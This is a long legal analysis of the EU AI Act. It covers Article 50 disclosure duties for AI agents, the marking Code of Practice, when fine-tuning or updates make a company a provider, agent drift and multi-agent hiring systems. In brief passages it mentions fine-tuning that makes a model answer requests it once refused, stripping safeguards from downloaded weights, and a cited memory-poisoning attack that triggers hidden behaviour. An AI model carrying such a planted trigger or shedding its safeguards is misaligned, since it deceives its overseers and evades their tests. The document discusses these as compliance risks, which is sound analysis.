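Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at content that one has produced. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI systems of every risk class, including open-source ones. The exemption for older high-risk systems does not apply to Article 50.

### Provider duties and deployer duties

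Providers must build disclosure into the system, and deployers must disclose particular uses of it. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

| Paragraph | Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people who deal with it directly learn that it is AI | This is already obvious |
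| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the user's input |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating | None for ordinary companies |
| 50(4), deep fakes | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | A lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
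| 50(4), text | Deployer | Disclose the same for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Human review or editorial control, together with editorial responsibility |

Each duty also has an exception for law enforcement. An emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. A biometric categorisation system uses such data to sort people into groups, for example by age. A deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated image, video or audio content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

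Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or the content. A hidden watermark does not meet this requirement, because people cannot see or hear it. A provider whose agent watermarks every email must therefore still make the agent disclose that it is an AI system.

The grace period for systems already on the market covered only the marking duty and ended on 2 December 2026. Companies do not have to label deep fakes they made before August, but they must label public-interest text that AI generated before August if they published it later.

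### Do the Commission's guidelines cover agents?

Nair (2026) claims in *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks* that none of the European Commission's documents on Article 50 mentions agents. The Commission's press release of 20 July, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), does mention them, but only in a quotation from Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen.

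The text of the guidelines shows that Nair is wrong. It names agents repeatedly and has a long paragraph about them. The European Commission applies Article 50(1) to any agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with other people while it makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts. It expects such an agent to:

- disclose that it is an AI system and on whose behalf it is acting
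- identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person, if its provider cannot determine this in advance
- identify itself again to the person instructing it at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on other agents' output

Nair also complains that the guidelines do not explain where disclosure belongs in a chain of actions, such as when an agent researches a topic, drafts a document and submits it to an outside platform. The guidelines answer most of this. The marking duty covers only content that people will perceive, so the finished document needs a mark but the agent's reasoning and web requests do not. If the agent may deal with a person at the platform, it has to identify itself there.

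A court might reject the requirement to name the person behind the agent, because Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission adds the naming requirement in its guidelines because it wants transparency about delegated authority. But a supplier who receives an order from an unknown agent will want to know whose agent it is anyway, so a provider loses little by following the guidelines.

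The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their application until they were formally adopted in all languages. The download page, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also addresses agents in its explanation of Article 50(1).

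### An agent emails a supplier's employee

Suppose the hospital buys a purchasing agent that emails a glove supplier about a late delivery and answers the reply itself. The agent's provider must ensure that the supplier's employee learns that the message comes from an AI system acting for the hospital. This duty applies even though the employee represents a company. The European Commission suggests, for example, putting an AI label at the top of the email. Signing the email "Purchasing assistant" would be too ambiguous.

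No exception applies. The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to those where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. Here, a person could easily have written the email about gloves. The exception suits an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI.

Article 50(1) does not apply if the hospital's buyer uses the agent only to draft the email, then reviews and sends it personally, because the supplier's employee is then dealing with the buyer. The mere possibility of human review is not enough. The Utrecht company's rejection emails are a borderline case, because a recruiter approves them but the agent sends them. The guidelines refer to output that humans have "properly reviewed and sent", so the company should include the notice. From December 2027, the hospital can combine this notice with the one that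 Article 26 requires for people affected by high-risk systems.

If the supplier also uses an agent and no person sees the email, Article 50(1) does not apply. The hospital's agent will rarely have this information, so it should include the notice anyway.

The provider must also mark the email's text under Article 50(2), unless it is very short. The hospital does not have to label the text under Article 50(4), because private correspondence is not published text.

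Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers, so it is unclear whether the hospital would breach it by deleting the notice from the email template. The provider should put the notice in a part of the message that customers cannot edit.

### An agent phones a customer

Suppose an electricity company's agent phones a customer about an unpaid bill. The agent's provider must ensure it says at the start of the call that it is an AI system, and a tone alone is not enough. Under the guidelines, the agent should also name the electricity company. The provider cannot rely on the exception for obvious cases, because the company's customers include elderly people and others who may not recognise a synthetic voice.

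One notice is enough for most calls. The European Commission says reminders are likely to be needed when people are more easily misled, for example when they seek financial advice or make a complaint. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever the customer asks.

The electricity company has its own duty to disclose a deep fake if the agent's voice is one, as the cloned voice of a real employee could easily be. The Commission also counts people who could plausibly exist as "existing" persons, which stretches the word and might make any realistic synthetic voice a deep fake. This makes little practical difference here, because a clear spoken notice at the start of the call should satisfy both duties. The company should still listen to the notice itself, since its duty applies even if the provider built the agent.

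If the agent infers from the customer's voice that she is angry, the company also has to tell her that it is using emotion recognition. Inferring anger from a transcript probably does not count as emotion recognition under the Act, because the words alone are not biometric data.

The provider must normally mark the synthetic speech as well. The Commission allows an exception for live content if marking is not technically feasible, the listener knows that AI generated it, and nobody records it or passes it on. A company that records its customer calls therefore cannot use this exception.

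### An agent posts a report that a human edited

Suppose the hospital's agent drafts a report on infection rates, a communications officer edits it, and the agent posts it on the hospital's website. Because public health is a matter of public interest and anyone can read the website, the hospital, as deployer, must tell readers that AI generated the text unless the editorial exception applies. If the agent posted the report only on the hospital's intranet, the text would not count as published.

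The exception has two conditions. Someone with relevant knowledge must have reviewed the substance of the report, or an editor must have exercised real control over it. A person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. The hospital has to label the report if the communications officer only corrected the grammar, but not if an infection specialist checked the figures against laboratory data and the hospital took responsibility for publication. The hospital should also make it easy to find contact details for whoever is responsible.

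The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the human sign-off, so the order of events is especially important with an agent. If the agent adds a new summary while posting the report, the hospital has to review the report again or label it. It would be safer to let the agent post only the exact file the reviewer approved.

Human review removes only the need for a visible label on text. The agent's provider must still mark the draft, and the hospital must still label an AI-generated photograph of a ward if it is a deep fake. If the agent answers readers' comments, it must also tell those readers that it is an AI.

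### What signing the marking and labelling code proves

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply with Article 50(2) and (4). Its two sections cover marking by providers and labelling by deployers. The Commission and the AI Board have assessed the Code as adequate.

Providers who sign generally add two marks to images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF or HTML. The first is digitally signed metadata recording that the content comes from AI, and the second is a watermark that software can detect but people cannot perceive. Plain text needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no watermark because current techniques are too unreliable at that length. Many of an agent's emails will be shorter than this, but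 those in HTML may still need the metadata.

Signatories must also offer a tool that detects their marks, usually free of charge. They may let only verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, detect watermarks in plain text. By 2 February 2027, they must adopt a solution that helps different providers' watermark detectors work together.

Signatory deployers label visual content and text with an EU icon or an equivalent that shows the letters "AI". They normally use a short spoken statement for audio-only content.

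On 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories to this code, of which 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section. Meta signed the provider section, though it refused to sign the GPAI Code.

As with the GPAI Code, signing is only a promise to adhere, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main benefit of signing is easier supervision, because authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures. They may also take those measures into account when setting a fine. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

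The Code does not cover Article 50(1) or (3), so a supplier's signature is not evidence that its agent tells people on the phone they are talking to an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies can choose their own measures for those duties. The Utrecht company may use a watermark and test results from the Californian developer, but it remains responsible for marking its agent's output.

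### Evidence worth keeping

Article 50 does not name any records, so each company has to decide how it would prove that it complied.

| Record | Paragraph | What makes it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Interface captures and recordings of test calls | 50(1) | One for each agent version, language and channel, with the date |
| Message templates | 50(1) | A version history, and proof that customers cannot remove the notice |
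| Reasons for treating the use of AI as obvious | 50(1) | A description of everyone likely to meet the agent, including vulnerable people |
| Marking test results | 50(2) | Detection rates and false alarms by type and length of content |
| Copies of notices and labels | 50(3) and (4) | The notice as people saw or heard it, with the date and place |
| Records of human editorial review | 50(4) | The reviewer, the facts checked, and the approved and published versions |

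A screen capture shows that the notice appeared in a test, but an agent writes each email from scratch and may omit a notice that exists only as an instruction in its prompt. The provider can avoid this by having separate software insert the notice, and can automatically check sent messages for it. For phone calls, a provider that relies on the exception for live audio should record only test calls, because the exception would no longer apply if it recorded customers.

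Test results for marking should include the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate. Suppose a detector finds 95% of marked texts but also flags 1% of texts that people wrote. If 50 texts out of 1,000 carry the mark and people wrote the rest, it will flag about 48 marked texts and 10 others, so roughly one flag in six is wrong. The Code sets no maximum error rate, but it requires signatories to test whether marks survive ordinary changes such as compression, paraphrasing and translation, and deliberate attempts to remove or copy them.

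For editorial review, the Code requires most signatories to have a written policy and to name whoever is responsible, but not to document each review. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. With only a policy, the hospital could not prove that anyone checked the infection report. The hospital should record who reviewed the report, which figures they checked and when they approved it. It should also keep the approved file, because comparing it with the published version would show whether the agent changed anything after approval.

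## When does changing a model or system create new duties?

Test reports, oversight records and copies of notices describe an agent at a particular date, and most agents soon change. A change can create new duties in two ways. A company that modifies a GPAI model may become the provider of the modified model, depending mainly on how much computation the modification used. A change to a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, depending on what the first assessment covered. The two tests can have different results for the same change, so a company needs to apply both.

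### Modifying a model

The Act does not specify when fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) makes a company the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

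Training a language model often takes roughly 6 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Suppose the Utrecht company fine-tunes a downloadable model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
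| Threshold | One third of that | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 |

The fine-tuning uses one five-thousandth of the threshold amount of computation. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the company would need to train on a third of the original number of tokens, or 5 trillion, to reach the threshold. Even the 1 billion tokens it uses are equivalent to about 750,000 job applications of 1,000 words each.

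A modifier often won't know how much computation the original training took, because the Code of Practice's documentation form marks that figure as for authorities only. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other model. The 70-billion-parameter model falls under the second threshold, which is 63 times lower than the one based on its actual training computation. Fine-tuning on about 80 billion tokens would then be enough to make the company a provider. A company planning a large modification should therefore first ask the developer how much computation the original training took.

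The European Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30% if the company documents its method and assumptions. If the Utrecht company estimated its modification at 1.8 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be 2.3 × 10^24, which is above the threshold. The company should keep the calculation either way, because it has no other evidence that it did not become a provider.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. If the company uploads examples to the Californian developer's fine-tuning service, the developer keeps control of the model's weights. The Commission considers that control an important factor, so the developer may count as the modifier.

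A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the guidelines do not limit to the modification.

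A company that modifies a model for its own use may be exempt from the model duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, cites Recital 97, under which these duties do not apply to purely internal processes. To qualify, the process must not be essential to a product or service for others, affect people's rights, or involve a systemic-risk model. A hospital that ranked applicants with its own modified model would not qualify, because the ranking affects the applicants' rights.

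The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it uses. The developer has to update the documentation, but the changed model does not count as a new one. A model that was on the market before August 2025 therefore keeps its August 2027 deadline even if the developer has updated it since.

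### Is computation the right measure?

One objection to the compute threshold is that a change that uses little compute can still greatly alter how a model behaves. Training on a small set of examples can be enough to make a model answer requests it used to refuse. If the Utrecht company fine-tuned its model on the decisions of one biased employer, the model might rank applicants quite differently, even though the training used only 0.02% of the threshold. Adding a tool or removing an output filter can also change a system's behavior without any training.

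The European Commission accepts that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose this measure mainly because companies can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. A relative threshold also avoids penalising people who modify small models, since training a small model takes less computation than training a large one on the same data.

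The Commission also argues that a modification this large probably uses a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright, and creates risks that the original developer could not reasonably foresee. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold for now. It may amend the guidelines as technology changes, but the July 2025 version still appears current.

The objection is right about behaviour, but the one-third test determines who has to document the model and assess its systemic risks, not whether a change is safe. If the fine-tuned model is part of a high-risk agent, the agent's provider still has to consider whether the change affects the agent's compliance, even if the fine-tuning took little compute.

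The compute threshold works least well when a company uses little compute to remove the safeguards from a downloadable systemic-risk model and then publishes the result. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should anticipate small modifications in its own risk assessment, but the developer cannot control what others do with downloaded weights. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a modification significantly changed the systemic risk, so a company that deliberately removes safeguards should not rely only on falling below the threshold.

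### What is a substantial modification?

For high-risk systems, Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if its current customer simply keeps using it. If someone other than the provider made the change, that person becomes the new provider under Article 25(1)(b).

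The concept comes from EU product law. Schnurr traces it to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on product rules. Under the 2022 edition, a changed product counts as new if:

- the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
- someone sells the changed product or puts it into service

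A workshop that fits a much faster motor to a finished machine may therefore have made a new machine. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. It also states that a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. If the Utrecht company changes only how its agent ranks applicants, it has to repeat the accuracy and bias tests but can probably reuse the results of the email permissions test.

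The Act's test is whether compliance "is affected", which is slightly broader than the Blue Guide's wording because it could literally include an improvement. Reading the Act in light of the Blue Guide would exclude changes that only reduce risk. That reading is sensible, because otherwise a provider would have a reason not to fix a known fault. But the provider still needs test results to show that the change made nothing worse.

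Schnurr distinguishes changes to the model, to the surrounding system (such as its tools and prompts), to safeguards, and to the organisation. All of these can affect compliance, but organisational changes are easy to overlook. If the hospital lets the agent send rejections without a recruiter's approval, human oversight has changed even if the software is the same.

*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes guidelines on substantial modification in its list of the Commission's planned guidance. In the meantime, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers a useful comparison because it defines the term in almost the same way. According to Schnurr, the criteria in the Commission's draft guidance on that law include whether an update enables new kinds of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely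 Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced the final guidance, with 67 practical examples, in July 2026. A provider could borrow the method by asking whether an update creates new ways to reject someone wrongly. The thresholds are less useful because they concern cybersecurity.

### Four changes to a recruitment tool

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for ranking applicants, which the vendor assessed for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then also uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that judges candidates from videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. If the video feature infers candidates' emotions, it may be prohibited.

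Schnurr also describes four less clear variants but does not resolve them. The last column of the table gives the answer that best fits the Act.

| Change | Why it might be substantial | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | Substantial, unless the first assessment covered the other jobs |
| HR retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Results may shift between groups of applicants | Not substantial if the vendor planned for retraining and results stay within set limits |
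| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | The ranking changes although the code does not | Not substantial within the range the vendor tested |
| The vendor replaces the underlying GPAI model | Accuracy changes significantly | Substantial, unless the first assessment planned and tested for it |

The first variant is a hard case because the tool is still used only for recruitment. Schnurr thinks a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial, but finds an expansion within a single use ambiguous. The wording favours treating the expansion as substantial, since Article 3(23) refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed" and not to the Annex III entry. Tests on cashiers' applications provide little evidence of how the tool handles accountants' applications. If the change is substantial, the retailer would become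 the provider of software it did not write. As Schnurr notes, the Act does not appear to oblige the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor should require notice in the contract.

Retraining can reinforce the tool's errors even when the new data are of the same kind, because those data reflect decisions that the tool influenced. If the tool wrongly ranked older applicants low last year and the retailer therefore hired few of them, the new data will seem to confirm the ranking. The tests after retraining therefore need a fixed set of applications whose correct assessment does not depend on the tool's earlier rankings.

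The vendor provides the interface for changing the weights, so it can hardly deny that it foresaw changes, but it may not have assessed them. With eight criteria and five possible weights for each, HR can choose from 390,625 combinations. Some of these will be unfair. For example, a high weight for uninterrupted employment penalises people who took parental leave. The vendor should test the extreme settings and block any that fail. If the retailer bypasses the block, it risks becoming the provider.

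The model swap matters most for agents. The Utrecht company's supplier may regard the newer version as the same model under the GPAI rules because the supplier only trained the existing model further. The recruitment agent's provider must still assess how the swap affects the agent. An update that raised overall accuracy from 90% to 93% would still affect compliance if accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for the tenth of applicants with foreign diplomas. If the supplier made the swap without asking, the Utrecht company would probably still be responsible for the new assessment, because it remains the agent's provider.

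### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid many new assessments by covering planned changes in the first one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For other systems, the words "not foreseen or planned" in the definition of substantial modification lead to the same result.

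A plan for the Utrecht company's agent might cover corrections to prompts, quarterly retraining and a newer version of the same supplier's model. For each change, it would state:

- which tests the company will repeat, and on which applications
- the worst result it will accept, such as 0.2% of emails going to the wrong applicant
- how much the results may differ between groups of applicants
- who approves the release, and how to restore the previous version

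The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. If a company states only that it will adopt new models as they become available, it has foreseen a change without assessing it, and an authority would be right to reject that statement. Even a detailed plan can cover only what the company could judge when it wrote the plan. If the next model can operate a web browser and the current one cannot, the company should switch that ability off or treat it as outside the plan.

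The provider also chooses how broadly to define the first assessment, and Schnurr points out that this choice determines who has to carry out later ones. If the Utrecht company assesses its agent only for nursing posts, it needs fewer tests, but a hospital that uses the agent to hire doctors may become its provider. If the company assesses the agent for ten kinds of hospital job, customers have more freedom in how they use it, but the company needs evidence for each kind. Showing with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases takes about 300 tests without a serious error for each kind of job, or 3,000 for all ten.

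A broad description without tests to support it would be the worst option, because the provider would be responsible for uses it knows little about. A sensible approach is to cover the jobs customers are already asking for and add others through planned tests.

A plan that limits each update separately can miss gradual change. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification. He also wants routine updates to remain outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. His paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in that position. The argument is still reasonable if the periodic check takes place. Providers can already do this check by comparing each version with the first assessment.

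### Trying out a change on real applicants

Companies often test an update by giving it to a small share of users and comparing the results. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that a trial of an update could count as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. If it counts as use, the company might need a new conformity assessment before starting the trial.

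If the Utrecht company lets a new version decide which of 200 real applicants to reject, the second description fits better, because the applicants bear the consequences. Article 60 permits testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, but requires a testing plan, registration, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of those involved.

A less risky option is to let the new version rank copies of the same applications without showing anyone the results. The trial doesn't affect any applicant, and the company can compare both versions on identical cases. The company still needs a legal basis under data protection law for using the applications this way, and it should record that nobody could see the trial rankings.

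### When an agent changes without an update

An agent's behaviour can also change even if nobody releases a new version. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases, including expected adaptation and continued learning. Adaptation the provider expected, such as choosing from a documented list of tools or using information from earlier in a conversation, is not a substantial modification if the provider tested it and included it in the first assessment. In continued learning, the agent updates its model's weights from data it collects in use. Unless the provider planned for this, any resulting change in behaviour may be a substantial modification.

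Behavioural drift is the hardest case. It can have several causes in the recruitment agent:

- **Memory.** The agent notes that one manager prefers applicants who live nearby. Months later, it ranks applicants for every ward partly by postcode.
- **New tool combinations.** The agent starts checking managers' calendars before it ranks applicants, and favours those who are free when the manager is. Each tool works as intended, but part-time applicants lose out.
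- **Changed data.** Many applicants start to write their CVs with AI. The CVs become so similar that small differences in wording decide the ranking.

The first two causes can arguably be substantial modifications. Article 3(23) requires a change to the system but does not require a person to make it. If the hospital only used the agent as instructed, it has not made a modification under Article 25(1)(b), so the Utrecht company remains the provider and has to reassess the agent. The third cause, changed applications, does not modify the agent but can make it less accurate than stated in the instructions for use. The provider then has to act under its monitoring and accuracy duties.

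Nannini and colleagues regard the mismatch between product law and continuous change as the deepest tension in the current rules. The Blue Guide's test is built around a distinct event, such as a software patch, and depends on whether someone has sold or supplied the changed product. An agent that gradually accumulates memories changes without any such event. Article 43(4) solves part of this problem by requiring a new assessment even if only the current customer uses the modified system. But it does not specify when an agent that changes a little every week counts as modified, so the provider has to set that point itself.

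### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot comply, because the provider must be able to show that the agent still behaves as it did in the conformity assessment. A provider that cannot detect when the agent departs from that behaviour cannot meet the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and post-market monitoring. It also cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred, because it cannot distinguish a real change from the agent's normal variation between runs.

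Evidence on measuring drift is still limited. The paper cites a study by Rath of systems with several language-model agents, which introduced an Agent Stability Index and found three forms of drift: semantic, coordination and behavioural. The decline was measurable but uneven, so monitoring designed for slow, steady change could miss it. These results may not hold for a single recruitment agent. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues, who describe an attack in which someone plants false information in an agent's memory. The agent's behaviour then changes only when a particular trigger appears, so a routine test without the trigger would not detect the attack.

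There are good arguments against the claim. Article 12 requires only a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider may be able to detect that rankings have shifted, and stop the agent, without knowing which memory caused the shift. Drug regulators accept evidence that a medicine works even when nobody fully understands how, and an authority could take a similar view of an agent that repeatedly passes realistic tests.

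If drift can be measured, as Rath's results indicate, it can sometimes be traced. Much of it can also be avoided. The Utrecht company can clear the agent's memory after each vacancy, fix the list of tools and keep the same model version. These limits make the agent less flexible, but they leave far fewer ways for it to change unnoticed. Nannini and colleagues would probably agree, since they treat drift as an engineering problem and recommend storing dated versions of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour.

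The claim is therefore convincing in a narrower form. A provider that cannot tell whether its agent has left the assessed limits cannot show that the agent complies. This does not rule out every agent that has a memory or makes choices nobody can fully explain. Writing in April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found almost no validated methods for evaluating agents, but better tests may exist by December 2027, when the requirements start to apply to Annex III systems.

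### Systems already on the market

Systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules began are exempt, but under *Article 111* they lose that exemption if their design undergoes "significant changes" after that date. A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces equates a significant change with a substantial modification.

This comparison is hard to apply to older systems. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment, and most older systems never had such an assessment. On a strict reading, none of their changes were planned, so any update that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements would end the exemption. A milder reading would compare the system with its state on the day the rules began and ignore routine maintenance. This fits the recital's aim of avoiding disruption to the market. Under either reading, a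 company that relies on the exemption needs a complete record of the system as it was before that day.

The recital also refers to changes in a system's design "or intended purpose", but the article mentions only design. If a private clinic starts using an old recruitment agent for promotions without altering the software, it could argue that the exemption still applies under the article. The article carries more legal weight than the recital, but the clinic would be relying on a gap that the legislators probably did not intend.

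The exemption may be short-lived for agents that run on another company's model. Suppose the Utrecht company first sells its agent in November 2027, and the Californian developer withdraws the model in June 2028. The company has to move the agent to a new model, which may well be a significant change. If it is, the high-risk rules apply to the changed agent, and neither the article nor the recital mentions a further period to prepare. Before relying on the exemption, the company should find out how long the developer will keep the model available and have the technical file largely ready.

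### Records to keep for each change

Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of the agent's state, monitoring against the original assessment, automatic alerts and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. The Act does not prescribe these records in this form, but a provider would find it hard to defend its decisions without them.

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to prove |
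|---|---|---|
| Versioned baseline | Model version, prompts, tools, permissions, memory settings and test results at the first assessment, with dated snapshots afterwards | What the provider assessed, and what is different now |
| Change decision | The change, whether the plan covered it, which requirements it could affect, the reasons, the date and the person who decided | Why the provider did or did not carry out a new assessment |
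| Regression tests | Old and new results on the same applications, including failures | Whether the change made anything worse |
| Alert thresholds | The limit for each measure, how the provider chose it, every alert and the response | That the provider could notice drift and acted on it |

The provider should write the change decision before releasing the change. A decision written six months later, after an applicant has complained, is much weaker evidence. One line is enough for a minor change, such as a corrected spelling mistake in an email template. For a new model, the record needs the full test results and a comparison with the change plan. Decisions that a change was not substantial are the most important to keep, because an authority is likely to question them.

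A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has become worse. Small differences in the results can be due to chance. Suppose the old version made six serious errors in 3,000 tests and the new one made 12. If both versions were equally reliable, a result at least this bad would still occur about one time in eight. The company should run more tests before it concludes that the update is worse or that it is safe.

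Tests for drift have to use the agent as it is now, with the memory it has built up. A copy with an empty memory could pass every test while the hospital's own agent ranks people by postcode. Running the same applications through both is useful because a consistent difference in their results shows the effect of the memory.

The alert thresholds also need to account for chance variation. Suppose the agent normally shortlists 30% of 400 applicants a month. Chance alone will move the figure by more than about 4.6 percentage points in roughly one month in 20. If the company monitors ten independent measures with limits this tight, it will get at least one false alarm in about 40% of months, and staff will soon ignore the alerts. Widening the limit to about seven points reduces this to around 3% of months, but smaller shifts will go undetected. The company can check for these by replaying a fixed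 set of applications every week, since changes in the applicant pool cannot affect the result.

Snapshots of an agent's memory may contain personal data. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority wants organisations to separate an agent's memory by purpose and user, set strict retention periods and be able to erase a person's data. A snapshot that keeps everything indefinitely would prevent this. The company can instead store the memory's settings and the results of the replayed tests for the full ten years, and delete the applicants' details from the snapshots when the retention period for those details ends. If it expects to need a full memory for an investigation, it should record why and for how long.

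## Who holds the evidence when several agents act together?

A provider can track changes to its own agent, but that agent may work with agents from other companies. The Act has no test for where one AI system ends and the next begins. Five agents that share a job could therefore count as one AI system or five, which affects who has to prove what.

### One system or five?

Suppose five agents handle a hospital's hiring. They write the advertisement, find candidates, screen them, book interviews and send messages.

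| | One system | Five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever sells the combination under its own name or builds it for its own use | The maker of each agent, for that agent only |
| Risk assessment | Covers what the agents do together | Covers each agent and the foreseeable effects of other systems on it |
| Technical file | One file, with tests of the whole process | Five files, and possibly no test of the whole process |
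| Update to one agent | May substantially modify the whole system | Matters legally only for the updated agent |

Treating the agents as five systems can hide errors. If each agent handles 98% of applicants correctly, the error rate in each file can accurately be given as 2%. But if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, almost 10% of applicants will be affected by at least one. Treating the agents as one system puts those errors in a single file, but makes one company responsible for agents it may not have built and cannot inspect.

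The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat agents whose joint outputs influence a decision as one system, but only "for the purpose of high-risk classification". This rule makes all five hiring agents high-risk, but doesn't settle who their provider is or how many technical files they need. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons welcomed the rule as a helpful signal, given how common agentic systems are becoming.

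If one company designs the five agents and sells them together, it is the provider of the whole. A hospital that buys them from different makers and connects them itself is harder to classify. No maker sells the combination, so the hospital has arguably developed an AI system and put it into service for its own use, which would make it the provider. The hospital could reply that it only connected finished products.

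A sensible test would be who designed the connections between the agents. A hospital that follows the makers' instructions for linking their agents looks like a deployer. If it writes its own rules for what the agents pass to each other and what they do with it, it looks more like a provider. The Act does not set out this test, so the hospital should at least record who designed each connection.

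### Four assessed systems and one permitted update

Schnurr describes a large hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors before, during and after surgery. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and performs acceptably alone. The hospital's clinical information system passes outputs between the four.

| System | What it does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Estimates a patient's risk of major complications, or of death within 30 days, before the operation | Test results and health records |
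| Anaesthesia adviser | Monitors vital signs during the operation and suggests how much anaesthetic to give | The risk score, so that it treats high-risk patients more cautiously |
| Ward alarm | Warns staff if a patient deteriorates after the operation | The patient's risk class, which makes the alarm more sensitive for high-risk patients and less sensitive for others |
| Bed planner | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | The probability of deterioration from the ward alarm |

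The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had described such updates in advance, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia adviser and the ward alarm may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested, and the alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

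Suppose the update moves 100 of every 1,000 patients from the high-risk to the low-risk class. The new class may be correct for nearly all of them. But the ward alarm now monitors these 100 at a lower sensitivity, which its vendor set for the patients the old score classed as low-risk. If one of the 100 deteriorates, the warning may come late. By then the bed planner, which relies on the alarm, may have suggested sending the patient home.

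Every vendor can still produce a good technical file. The risk score's file shows an improvement, and the alarm's file shows that nothing changed. Schnurr uses the case to ask where the modification took place and who is responsible for it, but answers neither question.

If the four systems count as one, the update may well be a substantial modification of the whole, because nobody planned for it in any assessment of the combination. The hospital might then be the provider of a combined medical system, with duties few hospitals could meet.

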